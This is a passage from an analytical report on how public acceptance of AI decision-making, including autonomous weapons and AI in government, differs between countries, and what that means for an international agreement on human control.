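Self-censorship would have to be severe to remove that lead. If it inflated China's 75% support for AI members of parliament by as much as it inflated support for the regime in the web survey, true support would be between 53% and 59%, still well above the American 40%. With the largest overstatement in the other study, 28.5 points, it would be about 47%, slightly below the European average. These corrections are illustrative, because wanting to replace members of parliament is not an obviously loyal answer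 in China, and fear might have lowered the figure. The comparison also depends on how strongly people felt, since only 15% of Chinese respondents were "strongly" in favour, compared with 34% of Spaniards.

Later polls in the series asked about different subjects again, so they cannot extend the earlier trend. Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational "AI divide"* reports that 34% of young Europeans would trust an AI app to vote for them, and IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) found that 90% of Europeans would prefer an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. Questions that specify how much authority the AI would have are more useful. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked Germans about several levels of authority and found them sceptical overall. That would be hard to guess from the 46% who favoured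 giving parliamentary seats to an AI.

### How small variance shares produce large gaps

Even if every answer were comparable, the share of variance between countries and the percentages in polls could give opposite impressions of how much countries differ. In the military survey, only 4.8% of the variance in support lay between countries, which sounds too small to matter to a treaty. Jungherr and colleagues did not convert this share into percentages of supporters, but their figures allow a rough conversion.

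The variance is 0.079 between countries and 1.57 within them, so the standard deviations (the square roots) are 0.28 and 1.25 points. Suppose answers in each country follow a bell curve with the same spread, and everyone above the overall average counts as a supporter. In a country whose average is one between-country standard deviation (0.28 points) above the overall average, 59% of people would then be supporters, because the overall average is 0.28 / 1.25 = 0.22 within-country standard deviations below the national average.

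| Position of the two countries | Support in the higher country | Support in the lower country | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One between-country standard deviation above and below the average | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Two between-country standard deviations above and below the average | 67% | 33% | 34 |

Fairly typical countries can therefore differ by 18 points, and extreme ones by 34 points with majorities on opposite sides, even when the share is less than 5%.

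The conversion is only approximate, because it uses the combined score, which failed the test for comparing averages, and because the spread of answers differed between countries. The result also depends heavily on the score above which someone counts as a supporter. The overall average was close to 5 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. If everyone above 4 counts as a supporter, support is about 85% in a country one standard deviation above the average and 72% in a country one standard deviation below it, so a proposal that even lukewarm supporters accept would have a majority in both. A proposal that only people with above-average support for military AI accept would have a majority in the first country but not the second.

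## Do findings from one country hold in others?

People in different countries have different habits when answering surveys, which makes it risky to compare how willing they are to accept AI, but these habits distort experiments less. Suppose Chinese respondents add half a point to every answer out of politeness. If researchers randomly assign them to read one of two texts, both groups add the same half point, so the difference between the groups is still correct. Researchers can compare a text's effect in China with its effect elsewhere, even if the national averages are unreliable. A habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would be a bigger problem, because it would also shrink the difference between the groups.

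Few researchers have run the same experiment in several countries. Much of the evidence on why people accept or reject decisions by AI comes from studies whose respondents all live in one country, usually the United States.

### Why so many respondents are American

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) observed that experiments on how far people rely on automated advice tend to use small American samples. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, 2025) found a similar focus on the United States in research on attitudes to drone strikes, and studied Italy, Poland and Germany instead.

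Even researchers who work in Europe often recruit Americans for their studies, partly because it is cheap. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach worked at a Max Planck institute in Bonn, but for *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2022) they recruited 1,598 people in the United States through MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants earned $1.50 each for about eight minutes' work, or about $2,400 in total. Adding Brazil or China would have required translations, new participants, and scenarios that fit the country's institutions.

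Researchers also have substantive reasons for surveying Americans. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach chose the United States because the systems they described had mostly been developed or used there or in Switzerland. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, who worked in Prague and Hamburg, surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons for *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) because the United States leads in developing them. That is a good reason to study Americans' views, but it doesn't show that people in other countries share them.

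The best-known objection to relying on such samples comes from Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, who argued in 2010 that behavioural scientists were drawing conclusions about humans in general from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They compared evidence from different societies and found that people from WEIRD ones were often unusual, even in how strongly some optical illusions fooled them. For decisions by AI, democracy may be the most important of these five characteristics. Respondents who read that an official will check the AI's decision have to imagine that official, and they may imagine a different one if they can vote their government out. The argument is a reason not to generalise without evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular finding about AI doesn't hold in other countries.

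### Levels and causes

A finding can carry over in two respects. People elsewhere may accept AI to the same degree, which is a question about levels, or the same things may make them more or less accepting, which is a question about causes. A simple formula shows why the answers can differ:

odds of acceptance = starting odds × effect of the information

The odds of acceptance are the number of people who accept something divided by the number who don't. An experiment in one country estimates these numbers only for that country. Suppose that evidence of an AI system's accuracy doubles the odds everywhere. In a country where 13% of people accepted the system, acceptance rises to 23%. In a country where 40% accepted it, acceptance rises to 57%. The odds double in both countries, but only the second gains a majority. A minister could learn from a foreign experiment which argument persuades people,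 but would need a local poll to find out whether it would persuade enough of them.

### Autonomous drones in the United States

Research on autonomous weapons offers the clearest case of a cause that applies in more than one country. In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-authorised operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander plans to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send one of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one drone, and a computer program chooses it for the other without further human input. Participants said which drone they preferred the commander to use.

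Some participants were given no information about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents. Others read that the risk was equal, or higher for the piloted drone.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

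Only the 7% comes directly from the paper. The other percentages are conversions from its odds ratios, which show how much the odds of preferring the autonomous drone changed from one row to the next. Those odds doubled when the text said the risks were equal, then rose tenfold when the piloted drone became modestly riskier. The increase in the last row was too small to distinguish from chance.

So a modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. This casts some doubt on the view that publics share a firm limit. Rosendorf and colleagues note that 66% of opponents in the 2020–21 Ipsos poll said that letting machines make lethal decisions would cross a moral line. But in the experiment, many people seem to have cared more about civilian deaths than about crossing that line. About a third still chose the human pilot when that put many more civilians at risk, and these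 people are the most likely to hold a firm limit.

Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if these prove better than humans at telling civilians from fighters, and that a ban might then be hard to sustain. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the experiment tested. Participants chose between two drones for a strike that would happen either way, so someone who wants a treaty against autonomous weapons could still prefer the drone that kills fewer civilians.

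A separate survey of 300 Americans helps explain the 7%. Shown the version that did not mention risk, they guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. A poll question that omits the error rate is therefore not neutral, because respondents assume the machine makes more mistakes. Yet even people who guessed that the risks were equal mostly preferred the piloted one, so fear of mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

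Accountability and human dignity, two arguments that feature heavily in debates on autonomous weapons, had much less effect. Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this made them no more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to prefer it. And 71% saw no difference in human dignity between death by one drone and by the other, although 41% considered killing by a computer program less ethical.

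### The same question in four countries

This experiment's results could have been unusual because all the participants were American and many of them would regard the enemy as terrorists. People may approve of almost any weapon against terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore ran an experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information about risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Rosendorf's staff page at IFSH, a Hamburg institute, dates the resulting article, *Mind over Metal*, to February 2026.

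According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the study, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, but Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall than those in the other three. The type of enemy had no significant effect.

These countries differ in wealth, military power and political system, which makes them a demanding test. A finding that holds in both Germany and China is unlikely to depend on democracy or on American attitudes to war. The result for the enemy also suggests that mentioning insurgents probably did not inflate American support in the earlier experiment.

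The experiment is better evidence against large differences between the four publics than against modest ones, because comparing an effect between countries takes far more respondents than detecting it in one. To find a difference half as large as the effect itself, with the same confidence, researchers need about eight times as many respondents in each country. The experiment also doesn't show whether Germans or Brazilians would be as unmoved as Americans by the arguments about accountability and dignity, because the researchers varied only the risk and the enemy.

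Levels of support are less stable than the formula implies, even within one country. Only 7% of Americans preferred the autonomous drone when they knew nothing about its accuracy, but about a quarter supported autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll. Much of this gap comes from differences in the questions. When pollsters simply asked whether people opposed such weapons, American opposition hardly changed. It was 55% in a 2013 poll that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, and almost the same in both Ipsos polls.

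Countries can also rank differently from one study to another. Ipsos's 2018 poll found slightly more support in Brazil than in China, but the four-country experiment found more in China. Results from the United States are therefore a poor guide to opinion in China or Brazil, and not always a good guide to how Americans would answer a different question.

### Taking advice from AI in nine countries

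Horowitz and Kahn covered more countries and measured behavior rather than approval. They tested about a thousand adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative, except in China and Russia, where they included only city dwellers. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The AI only advised, which is the mildest form of delegation.

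The recommendation was right or wrong at random, so participants could err by trusting it too much or too little. Relying too much on a machine's advice is called automation bias, the opposite of algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn expected automation bias to be most common among people who knew enough about AI to be impressed but not enough to recognise its limits.

The results broadly fit the expected pattern. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. That fall is the least certain result, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Reading that the algorithm had been extensively tested made people more likely to follow it, but only by about 1.7 percentage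 points.

Americans make up only a ninth of the sample, so the pattern is unlikely to be purely American. But Horowitz and Kahn analysed the nine countries together. Their model gives each country its own average, so it compares Swedes with other Swedes rather than with Russians, but it estimates a single effect of background for everyone. If the pattern were strong in six countries and absent in three, the combined result would still show a weaker version of it. The study therefore shows that background has an effect on average across the nine countries. To show that it has an effect in each one, the researchers would have to estimate it separately for every country and compare the results.

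Findings about the public may also not hold for the people who will use a system. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the young civilians. They followed a well-tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing, while the civilians followed the two at nearly the same rate.

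Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may teach officers when to rely on AI, but they do not claim that their study proves it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who did well in practice tended to take less advice. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. Because the civilians came from nine countries, the comparison also mixes differences between soldiers and civilians with differences between Americans and people from other countries.

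### Human involvement in the United States and the United Kingdom

Both weapons experiments varied facts about a machine. Findings about the people who supervise it may be less likely to hold in other countries. Many researchers and lawmakers assume that citizens find a decision by AI more acceptable if an official takes part in it, and evidence from the United States supports this.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described three kinds of public decision: searching people in areas where violent crime seems likely, admitting pupils to a school, and assigning refugees to the places where they are most likely to find work. Each participant read about all three, with the same division of labour between human and algorithm in each, and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

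| Division of labour | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| An official decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| An algorithm assesses the case, and an official always makes a separate assessment before deciding | 5.20 |
| An algorithm assesses the case, and an official only sometimes makes a separate assessment | 4.84 |
| An algorithm decides, and no official can override it | 4.64 |

Participants rated full autonomy as the least fair and an algorithm combined with a thorough official as the fairest. The gap was 0.56 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Participants rated the combination as less fair when the official usually went along with the algorithm, but still about as fair as a decision by an official alone. All four averages were above the middle of the scale, so the average participant did not consider even full autonomy unfair.

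Participants also estimated how accurate each procedure would be. Once the researchers adjusted for these estimates, the advantage of the thorough official over an official working alone fell from 0.25 to 0.11 points. People apparently preferred the thorough official largely because they expected fewer mistakes. The disadvantage of full autonomy fell only from 0.25 to 0.21 points, so people disliked it for reasons other than expected errors. Similarly, most participants in the Global Dialogues would not let AI set criminal sentences even if it were more accurate than humans.

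Men made up 63% of the sample, and nearly four in five participants had at least a four-year college degree, so it was not representative even of Americans. Results from earlier studies are also mixed. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite one with 600 participants that found no difference in fairness between bail decisions made by a judge alone and those made by a judge using a computer program. They cite another in which people rated algorithms as fairer than humans when the consequences were severe.

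In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, reading about AI in government made people feel less in control, even when the text described only its benefits. The researchers explain this with principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) that it cannot fully observe. In a democracy, citizens are the ultimate principal. Wuttke and colleagues warn of a "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage a government to hand more work to AI, until citizens realise they can no longer check its decisions or take the work back.

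This is only indirect evidence for keeping a human in the loop, because the researchers did not test whether giving an official the final say over the AI would restore citizens' sense of control. The explanation also assumes that citizens had some control over officials to begin with.

### Human involvement in China

That assumption is weaker in China, and a study of the country's Covid-19 health code suggests the opposite. The code was used to decide who had to quarantine, and it combined an algorithm's assessment of each person's risk with intervention by officials. *Power in the Loop*, a conference abstract from August 2026, describes how Chinese respondents judged quarantine decisions when they were confident that they posed no risk. The researchers presented the final decision as made either by a big-data model alone or with officials taking part.

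Respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials were involved. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for trust in local and central government, so general distrust of the state does not fully explain it. Ethnic minorities, women and people with a rural hukou (the household registration that determines access to many public services) were especially likely to see the fully automated decision as more legitimate. Communist Party members tended to see human involvement as more legitimate.

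The abstract gives neither the number of respondents nor the size of the effect, so it is evidence only of the effect's direction. Self-censorship may have biased the answers, but probably against the finding. Respondents afraid to criticise officials would call officials' decisions reasonable, which would make human involvement look more legitimate than it is. The bias would run the other way if people thought it more dangerous to criticise the automated system, perhaps because they associated it with the central government.

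The finding also agrees with IE University's 2021 poll, in which Chinese respondents were much more willing than Americans to let an AI decide on their mortgage. However, that poll did not ask about officials, and people may feel differently about replacing a quarantine officer than a bank employee.

### Why the results might point in opposite directions

*Power in the Loop* attributes the differences between groups to whether people expect the human in the loop to treat them fairly. On this account, people who have experienced prejudice expect more of it when an official can change the outcome, while party members have connections that make an official's discretion useful to them.

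If that is right, the average effect of human involvement could reverse between countries even if people with the same expectations react the same way everywhere. Suppose that people who expect fair treatment rate a decision half a point higher when an official takes part, and people who expect unfair treatment rate it half a point lower. Human involvement would then raise the average rating by 0.2 points in a country where 70% expect fair treatment and lower it by 0.2 points in a country where 30% do. Researchers who ran the experiment in one of these countries and applied the result to the other would get the direction of the effect wrong.

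The same mechanism may operate in the United States. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested few Black people worked in the local police department. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own study, participants rated decisions by a human alone as less fair in the policing scenario than in the other two. So differences between countries such as China and the United States may mostly reflect how many people in each trust the officials they deal with.

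But the American and Chinese studies differed in more than their respondents' nationality. The Americans judged a procedure without knowing its outcome, whereas the Chinese judged a decision that went against them and that they believed was wrong. People may forgive a machine for an error they would blame an official for, because the official could have looked at the case and corrected it. If so, Americans given a mistaken quarantine order might react like the Chinese respondents. The Chinese respondents were also judging a system they had lived under during a pandemic, while the Americans were reading about hypothetical ones.

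A direct test would use the same scenario in both countries and independently vary whether an official takes part and whether the decision turns out to be wrong. Researchers would also need to ask participants beforehand how fairly they expect officials to treat them. If the Chinese–American difference disappeared among people with the same expectations, trust in officials would explain it better than nationality. If the difference remained, something else about the two countries would have to explain it.

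### What one country's results can support

A single-country study is good evidence about its own country. An American diplomat who wants to know how voters at home would react to news about the accuracy of autonomous weapons can learn a lot from an American experiment, provided that the sample resembles the voters. A study of one country can also refute a universal claim. If the health code result holds up in the full study, it will refute the claim that human oversight makes AI decisions more legitimate in every country. That matters for any treaty that treats human approval as a safeguard in itself.

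A finding from one country is only a hypothesis about others, and some findings are more likely to hold elsewhere. People in very different countries probably care whether a weapon hits civilians, and information about that had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The value of an official's approval depends on how officials behave, which varies a great deal between countries and between groups within them. It therefore makes sense to expect findings about a machine's performance to hold in more countries than findings about its human supervisors. This is still a guess, because it rests on one four-country experiment and a conference abstract, but researchers could test it at little extra cost by adding a second, dissimilar country to studies they already plan to run.

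Nothing in these studies justifies assuming that a percentage found in one country holds in another. If 7% of Americans prefer an autonomous drone, the share in China could be well above or below that, and the only way to find out is to ask people in China the same question.

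## What explains the differences between countries

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why people accept AI more readily in some countries than in others: regime type (how democratic or authoritarian a country is), economic development, familiarity with AI, trust in institutions, and culture. Their effects are hard to separate because these factors tend to occur together. In the 47-country trust survey, for example, the least democratic countries, such as China, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, were also emerging economies, where people tend to use AI more.

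### Democracy and acceptance of AI

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) tested whether regime type explains the differences by comparing that survey's national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 on their elections, government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. They used regression to estimate how much acceptance of AI, trust in AI and perceived trustworthiness change with democracy among otherwise similar countries. Perceived trustworthiness covers expectations such as that AI is accurate and safe.

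The table shows how many points each attitude changed for each extra point on the democracy score. "AI literacy" covers how much people knew about AI, how able they felt to use it, and how many had received training in it.

| Also taken into account | Acceptance | Trustworthiness | Trust | Variation in acceptance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 | 49% |
| Age, gender, education and income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093* | 78% |
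| AI literacy | −0.034* | −0.068 | −0.051 | 88% |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044* | 92% |

*Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

More democratic countries accepted AI less. Before accounting for other factors, a country five points higher on the democracy index scored about 0.67 points lower on the five-point acceptance scale. Among countries with similar population, income and AI literacy, the difference shrank to 0.23 points.

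With everything taken into account, the result for trust was no longer significant, though the estimate is about the same size as the one for acceptance. It is much less precise, with a margin of error from roughly −0.11 to +0.02, so there may be no link or one more than twice as strong as estimated.

The pattern does not depend on a few extreme cases. When Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, the link between democracy and acceptance became stronger (−0.168 alone and −0.068 with all controls included). Two other democracy indices gave similar results, as did EIU scores from 2017. Because those scores predate the recent spread of AI, it is unlikely that AI produced the pattern by weakening democracy, which some researchers argue it can do.

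India fits the pattern badly, however. Average acceptance is 3.8 in both China and India, a level the simplest regression predicts for a country that scores about 2 out of 10 on democracy. China scores close to that, but India holds competitive elections and scores far higher. Something other than regime type must explain much of India's high acceptance.

### How regime type could affect attitudes

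Kiss and Rosa-García suggest three ways in which living under an authoritarian government might make people more accepting of AI:

- Habituation: people who are used to officials deciding without giving reasons may not expect reasons from an AI system either.
- Deference: people who have learned to defer to authority may accept AI because those in charge have introduced it.
- System justification: people tend to defend the system they live under. If its decisions are opaque, they may come to see opacity as normal and tolerate it in AI too.

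These mechanisms are plausible, but Kiss and Rosa-García did not measure any of them. Other evidence fits some of them better than others. In the traffic-camera experiment, Europeans and Americans found AI surveillance less transparent than conventional surveillance, while Chinese participants saw no significant difference, as habituation would predict. Deference should matter most for AI that the state uses, but the trust survey asked about generative AI, healthcare, human resources and AI in general. Self-censorship could produce the same pattern, if people under authoritarian governments feel they should praise a technology the state promotes.

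National averages also don't show which people hold which views. The regression would give the same result if the strongest supporters of AI in authoritarian countries were the people who most resented their government. That would contradict both the deference and the system justification explanations.

The regression also cannot establish that regime type causes the difference. Using democracy scores from 2017 does not solve this, because wealth, culture and schooling already differed between countries then. With all variables included, the regression estimates twelve numbers from only 47 countries, about one for every four countries, so a handful of unusual countries could change the results. Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge both limits and describe their findings as correlations.

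### Economic development and familiarity with AI

Average acceptance was 0.51 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. When Kiss and Rosa-García took democracy into account, the gap fell to 0.34 points. They report a reduction of 35 to 40%, but the reductions calculated from their figures are 35% for acceptance, 42% for trustworthiness and 45% for trust.

Democracy could account for more than a third of the gap between emerging and advanced economies. But taking economic group into account also cut the link between democracy and acceptance by almost half, from −0.133 to −0.071. Democracy and development overlap, and these figures cannot show which of them affects attitudes.

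Development could matter because people compare AI with the services they already have. Someone who would wait months to see a doctor has more to gain from an AI diagnosis than someone who can get an appointment tomorrow. The regressions did not include the quality of public services, so this remains a guess.

Familiarity with AI is a stronger candidate explanation. Adding AI literacy to a regression that already included the democracy score raised the explained variation in acceptance from 49% to 88% and reduced the link with democracy by three quarters. After controlling for AI literacy, democracy, income and the make-up of the population, acceptance was only 0.07 points higher in emerging economies, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

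People who like AI are more likely to try it, take courses in it and feel competent with it, so acceptance may increase AI literacy as well as result from it. If authoritarian governments promote AI training more than other governments do, regime type affects acceptance partly through literacy, and controlling for literacy hides part of that effect.

Familiarity with AI also predicts attitudes within countries. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes with AI, including lower costs, fair treatment and human oversight of critical decisions. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who felt able to explain AI to others were confident in 0.74 more of these outcomes, on average,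 than similar people in the same country who did not know what AI was.

Even so, a public does not necessarily trust AI more as it becomes more familiar with it. In the trust survey, average trust fell between 2022 and 2024 while use of AI spread. This may be because people who already like AI learn about it first, and those who learn about it later are less impressed.

### Differences among democracies

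The OECD survey suggests that regime type is not the main cause of these differences, because attitudes also vary among equally democratic countries. On average, 35% of people were confident about none of the six outcomes, and 22% were confident about at least five. Over 40% of people in Norway, Iceland, Ireland and the United Kingdom had little confidence in their government's use of AI, while Switzerland and South Korea had notably more people with positive expectations. Norway and Switzerland are both rich and among the most democratic countries in the world, so neither democracy nor wealth explains why they differ.

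Experience with digital government does not explain the differences between countries either, at least in Estonia. The country launched an AI assistant for public services in 2022, but over 40% of Estonians also had little confidence.

Confidence in regulation fits these differences better. In an OECD survey, 60% of people in Switzerland and 54% in South Korea thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies appropriately, compared with 33% in Estonia, 30% in Ireland, 28% in Slovakia and 26% in Latvia. In both Slovakia and Latvia, more than 40% of people had little confidence in government AI. Within countries, expecting appropriate regulation was more strongly linked to optimism about government AI than any other view on government that the OECD tested. People who expected it were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes. But the question gave AI as its example of a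 new technology, so the two measures partly overlap.

Britain and Japan are a closer comparison, because both are long-established parliamentary democracies with ageing populations and advanced technology. In November 2024, Steven Pickering, Martin Hansen and Yosuke Sunahara asked people in both countries how much they would support four uses of AI, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). They reported the results on administration in *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) and those on parliament in *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025). The last two columns show how much support changed for each extra point of trust in government on a seven-point scale, among people of similar age, gender, education and political views.

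| Use of AI | Support, Britain | Support, Japan | Effect of trust, Britain | Effect of trust, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple administrative tasks | 2.72 | 3.08 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Complex administrative tasks | 2.23 | 2.75 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Helping members of parliament decide | 2.12 | 2.48 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 | +0.02* | +0.05 |

*Not statistically significant.

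Japanese respondents were more supportive than British respondents of all four uses, and the gap was widest for AI that takes decisions for politicians, which nearly four in five Britons rejected outright. Japanese respondents were also less afraid of AI, saw more benefits in it and trusted their government more. These differences, together with differences in education and other personal traits, account for between half and three quarters of the gap on simple administrative tasks, a little under 40% of the gap on complex ones, and about a tenth of the gap on taking decisions for politicians. These are rough estimates based on how strongly each factor is linked with support.

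Part of the remaining gap may come from a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. If that habit is more common in Japan, it would raise the Japanese average most for the least popular proposal, which is where the gap was widest. The 47-country survey is another reason for caution, because in it Japanese people trusted AI slightly less than Britons did. One country can be more open than another to AI in government and still trust AI less in general.

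### Trust in government and distrust of officials

Trust in government could affect attitudes to AI in opposite ways. People who trust their government may also trust the AI it uses, or people who distrust officials may prefer a machine. The second idea has been popular for years. IE University's 2019 poll appeared to show that a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians, and a comment in the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) linked the result to growing mistrust.

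The British and Japanese results mostly support the first idea. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI do administrative work or help members of parliament. The results don't support the second idea, that people who distrust politicians find AI more attractive. The best test of it is support for AI that takes decisions for politicians. Trust made no significant difference to that support in Britain, and in Japan people who trusted the government were more supportive.

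Trust had only small effects, however. On simple administrative tasks, a Briton who gave the government the highest possible trust score would be about 0.8 points more supportive than one who gave it the lowest. When Pickering and colleagues also accounted for whether people feared AI or saw benefits in it, the effect fell by about half.

The OECD found that people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but that countries with high trust were not always more optimistic than countries with low trust. This is possible because a country's public can be wary of AI for other reasons, even if its more trusting members are less wary than the rest.

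Some experiments support the idea that distrust of human decision-makers makes people more willing to let AI decide. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, most participants wanted a human rather than an AI to allocate scarce resources, even though they thought the AI would be more impartial. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. The Chinese health code study is consistent with this, since groups that might expect prejudice from officials were especially likely to favour the fully automated decision.

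These results can be reconciled if people's trust in an AI depends on who controls it. Someone who distrusts the whole government has little reason to trust a system it bought and operates, but someone who expects a particular official to be unfair may see AI as a way around that official. Surveys on "AI in government" mostly bring the first situation to mind, while experiments with a biased decision-maker create the second.

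People can also trust a machine more than the company that built it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that participants in its dialogues trusted AI chatbots but not the companies that make them. They trusted chatbots more than faith or community leaders, and trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the project's figures for trust as 58% for chatbots and 28% for elected officials. But these totals do not show whether the people who distrusted officials also trusted chatbots.

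AI could itself cause distrust of officials. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes research in which people judged human decision-makers more harshly after being prompted to think about AI decisions. If that happens outside experiments, the spread of AI could lower people's opinion of officials, and researchers using surveys might then mistake that distrust for a cause of willingness to let AI decide.

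### Culture and stories about AI

The Moral Machine experiment (2018), a common starting point for discussions of culture and AI, provides little evidence about willingness to let AI decide. In this online study, people around the world said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Their answers differed between regions, but they were not asked whether a machine should make the choice.

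Kiss and Rosa-García tested one aspect of culture, individualism, meaning how much a society values personal independence over loyalty to the group. People in collectivist societies might accept decisions from above more readily, while individualists might insist on reasons. They had individualism scores for 42 of the 47 countries. When the regression included only individualism and democracy, more individualist countries accepted AI less, and individualism was more strongly linked than democracy to trust and perceived trustworthiness. When the regression also included AI literacy, income and the make-up of the population, democracy was still linked to acceptance, but individualism had almost no link.

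That is evidence against individualism as a separate cause of acceptance, but not against culture in general. Individualism is only one part of culture, and culture may also influence how many people use or study AI.

Another approach is to ask people which stories about AI they know. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23. They described four kinds of story: AI gives an army smarter weapons, AI overthrows its creators, AI raises doubts about what it means to be human, and AI becomes a friend or guardian. They then asked which stories people knew, which had influenced them most, and whether popular culture had shaped their views on regulation.

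People in all four countries knew these stories, and the one about smarter weapons was the best known. The stories' influence was strongest in India, where only 9% said none had influenced them, compared with 34% in Japan. More than a quarter of Indian respondents named other works, mostly Indian films such as *Robot*. Indians were also the most positive about military AI, and some welcomed it as protection for their soldiers. This matches India's unusual support for autonomous weapons in the Ipsos polls. But Indian respondents answered in English, so the survey covered only part of the country's culture.

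Japanese respondents were overwhelmingly negative about AI weapons, and some mentioned opposition to war or the country's pacifist constitution. People often assume that the Japanese are comfortable with machines because their popular culture is famous for friendly robots such as Astro Boy, but attitudes to war seem to have mattered more here than affection for robots. General ideas about a country's culture can therefore be misleading, and a cultural explanation has to specify which decision people would be handing over to AI.

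The survey could not establish that stories change opinions. Although 57% of Indians and 51% of Americans said popular culture had influenced their views on regulation, many respondents could not explain how. When asked, 76% of Japanese, 58% of French, 50% of Indian and 42% of American respondents said they did not know. Bode and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the link. They had also planned to survey China and Russia, but the polling company did not get legal approval there, so the study can't show whether stories about AI weapons differ under authoritarian governments.

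### Which gaps could close

If people in some countries are keener on AI because they know it better, the gaps between countries may narrow as AI spreads, and negotiators who disagree now could find it easier to agree in a few years. If the gaps come from how countries are governed, waiting will help much less, because most political systems change slowly.

The gap between the most and least trusting countries in the trust survey has barely narrowed in two years. That may be too short for a fair test, and familiarity could still matter if AI use grew about equally everywhere. But the result supports lasting causes, such as institutions or culture, more than it supports novelty.

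People's confidence in lasting institutions can change quickly. The share of South Koreans who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately rose by 12 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while the OECD average hardly changed. Confidence can also depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center (2025) found that, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. If many people in both parties would change their answers under a Democratic president, part of what looks like a lasting national attitude could change with an election.

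## How differing publics could complicate an agreement on human control

A government negotiating a human-control requirement has to satisfy both the other governments and anyone at home who could stop the agreement from taking effect. Public opinion on AI affects the talks mainly through what those people at home will accept. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this double task a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). His theory helps identify which differences between publics would obstruct an agreement.

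### Two-level bargaining

In Putnam's account, negotiators first reach a tentative agreement. Each then takes it home for ratification, where people can accept or reject it but cannot change it without reopening the talks. A country's win-set is every version of the agreement that would pass at home. Governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs to take effect, not only a vote in parliament. Ministries, interest groups or the general public may make that decision, and the country need not be a democracy. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. The theory therefore doesn't specify how much influence voters have.

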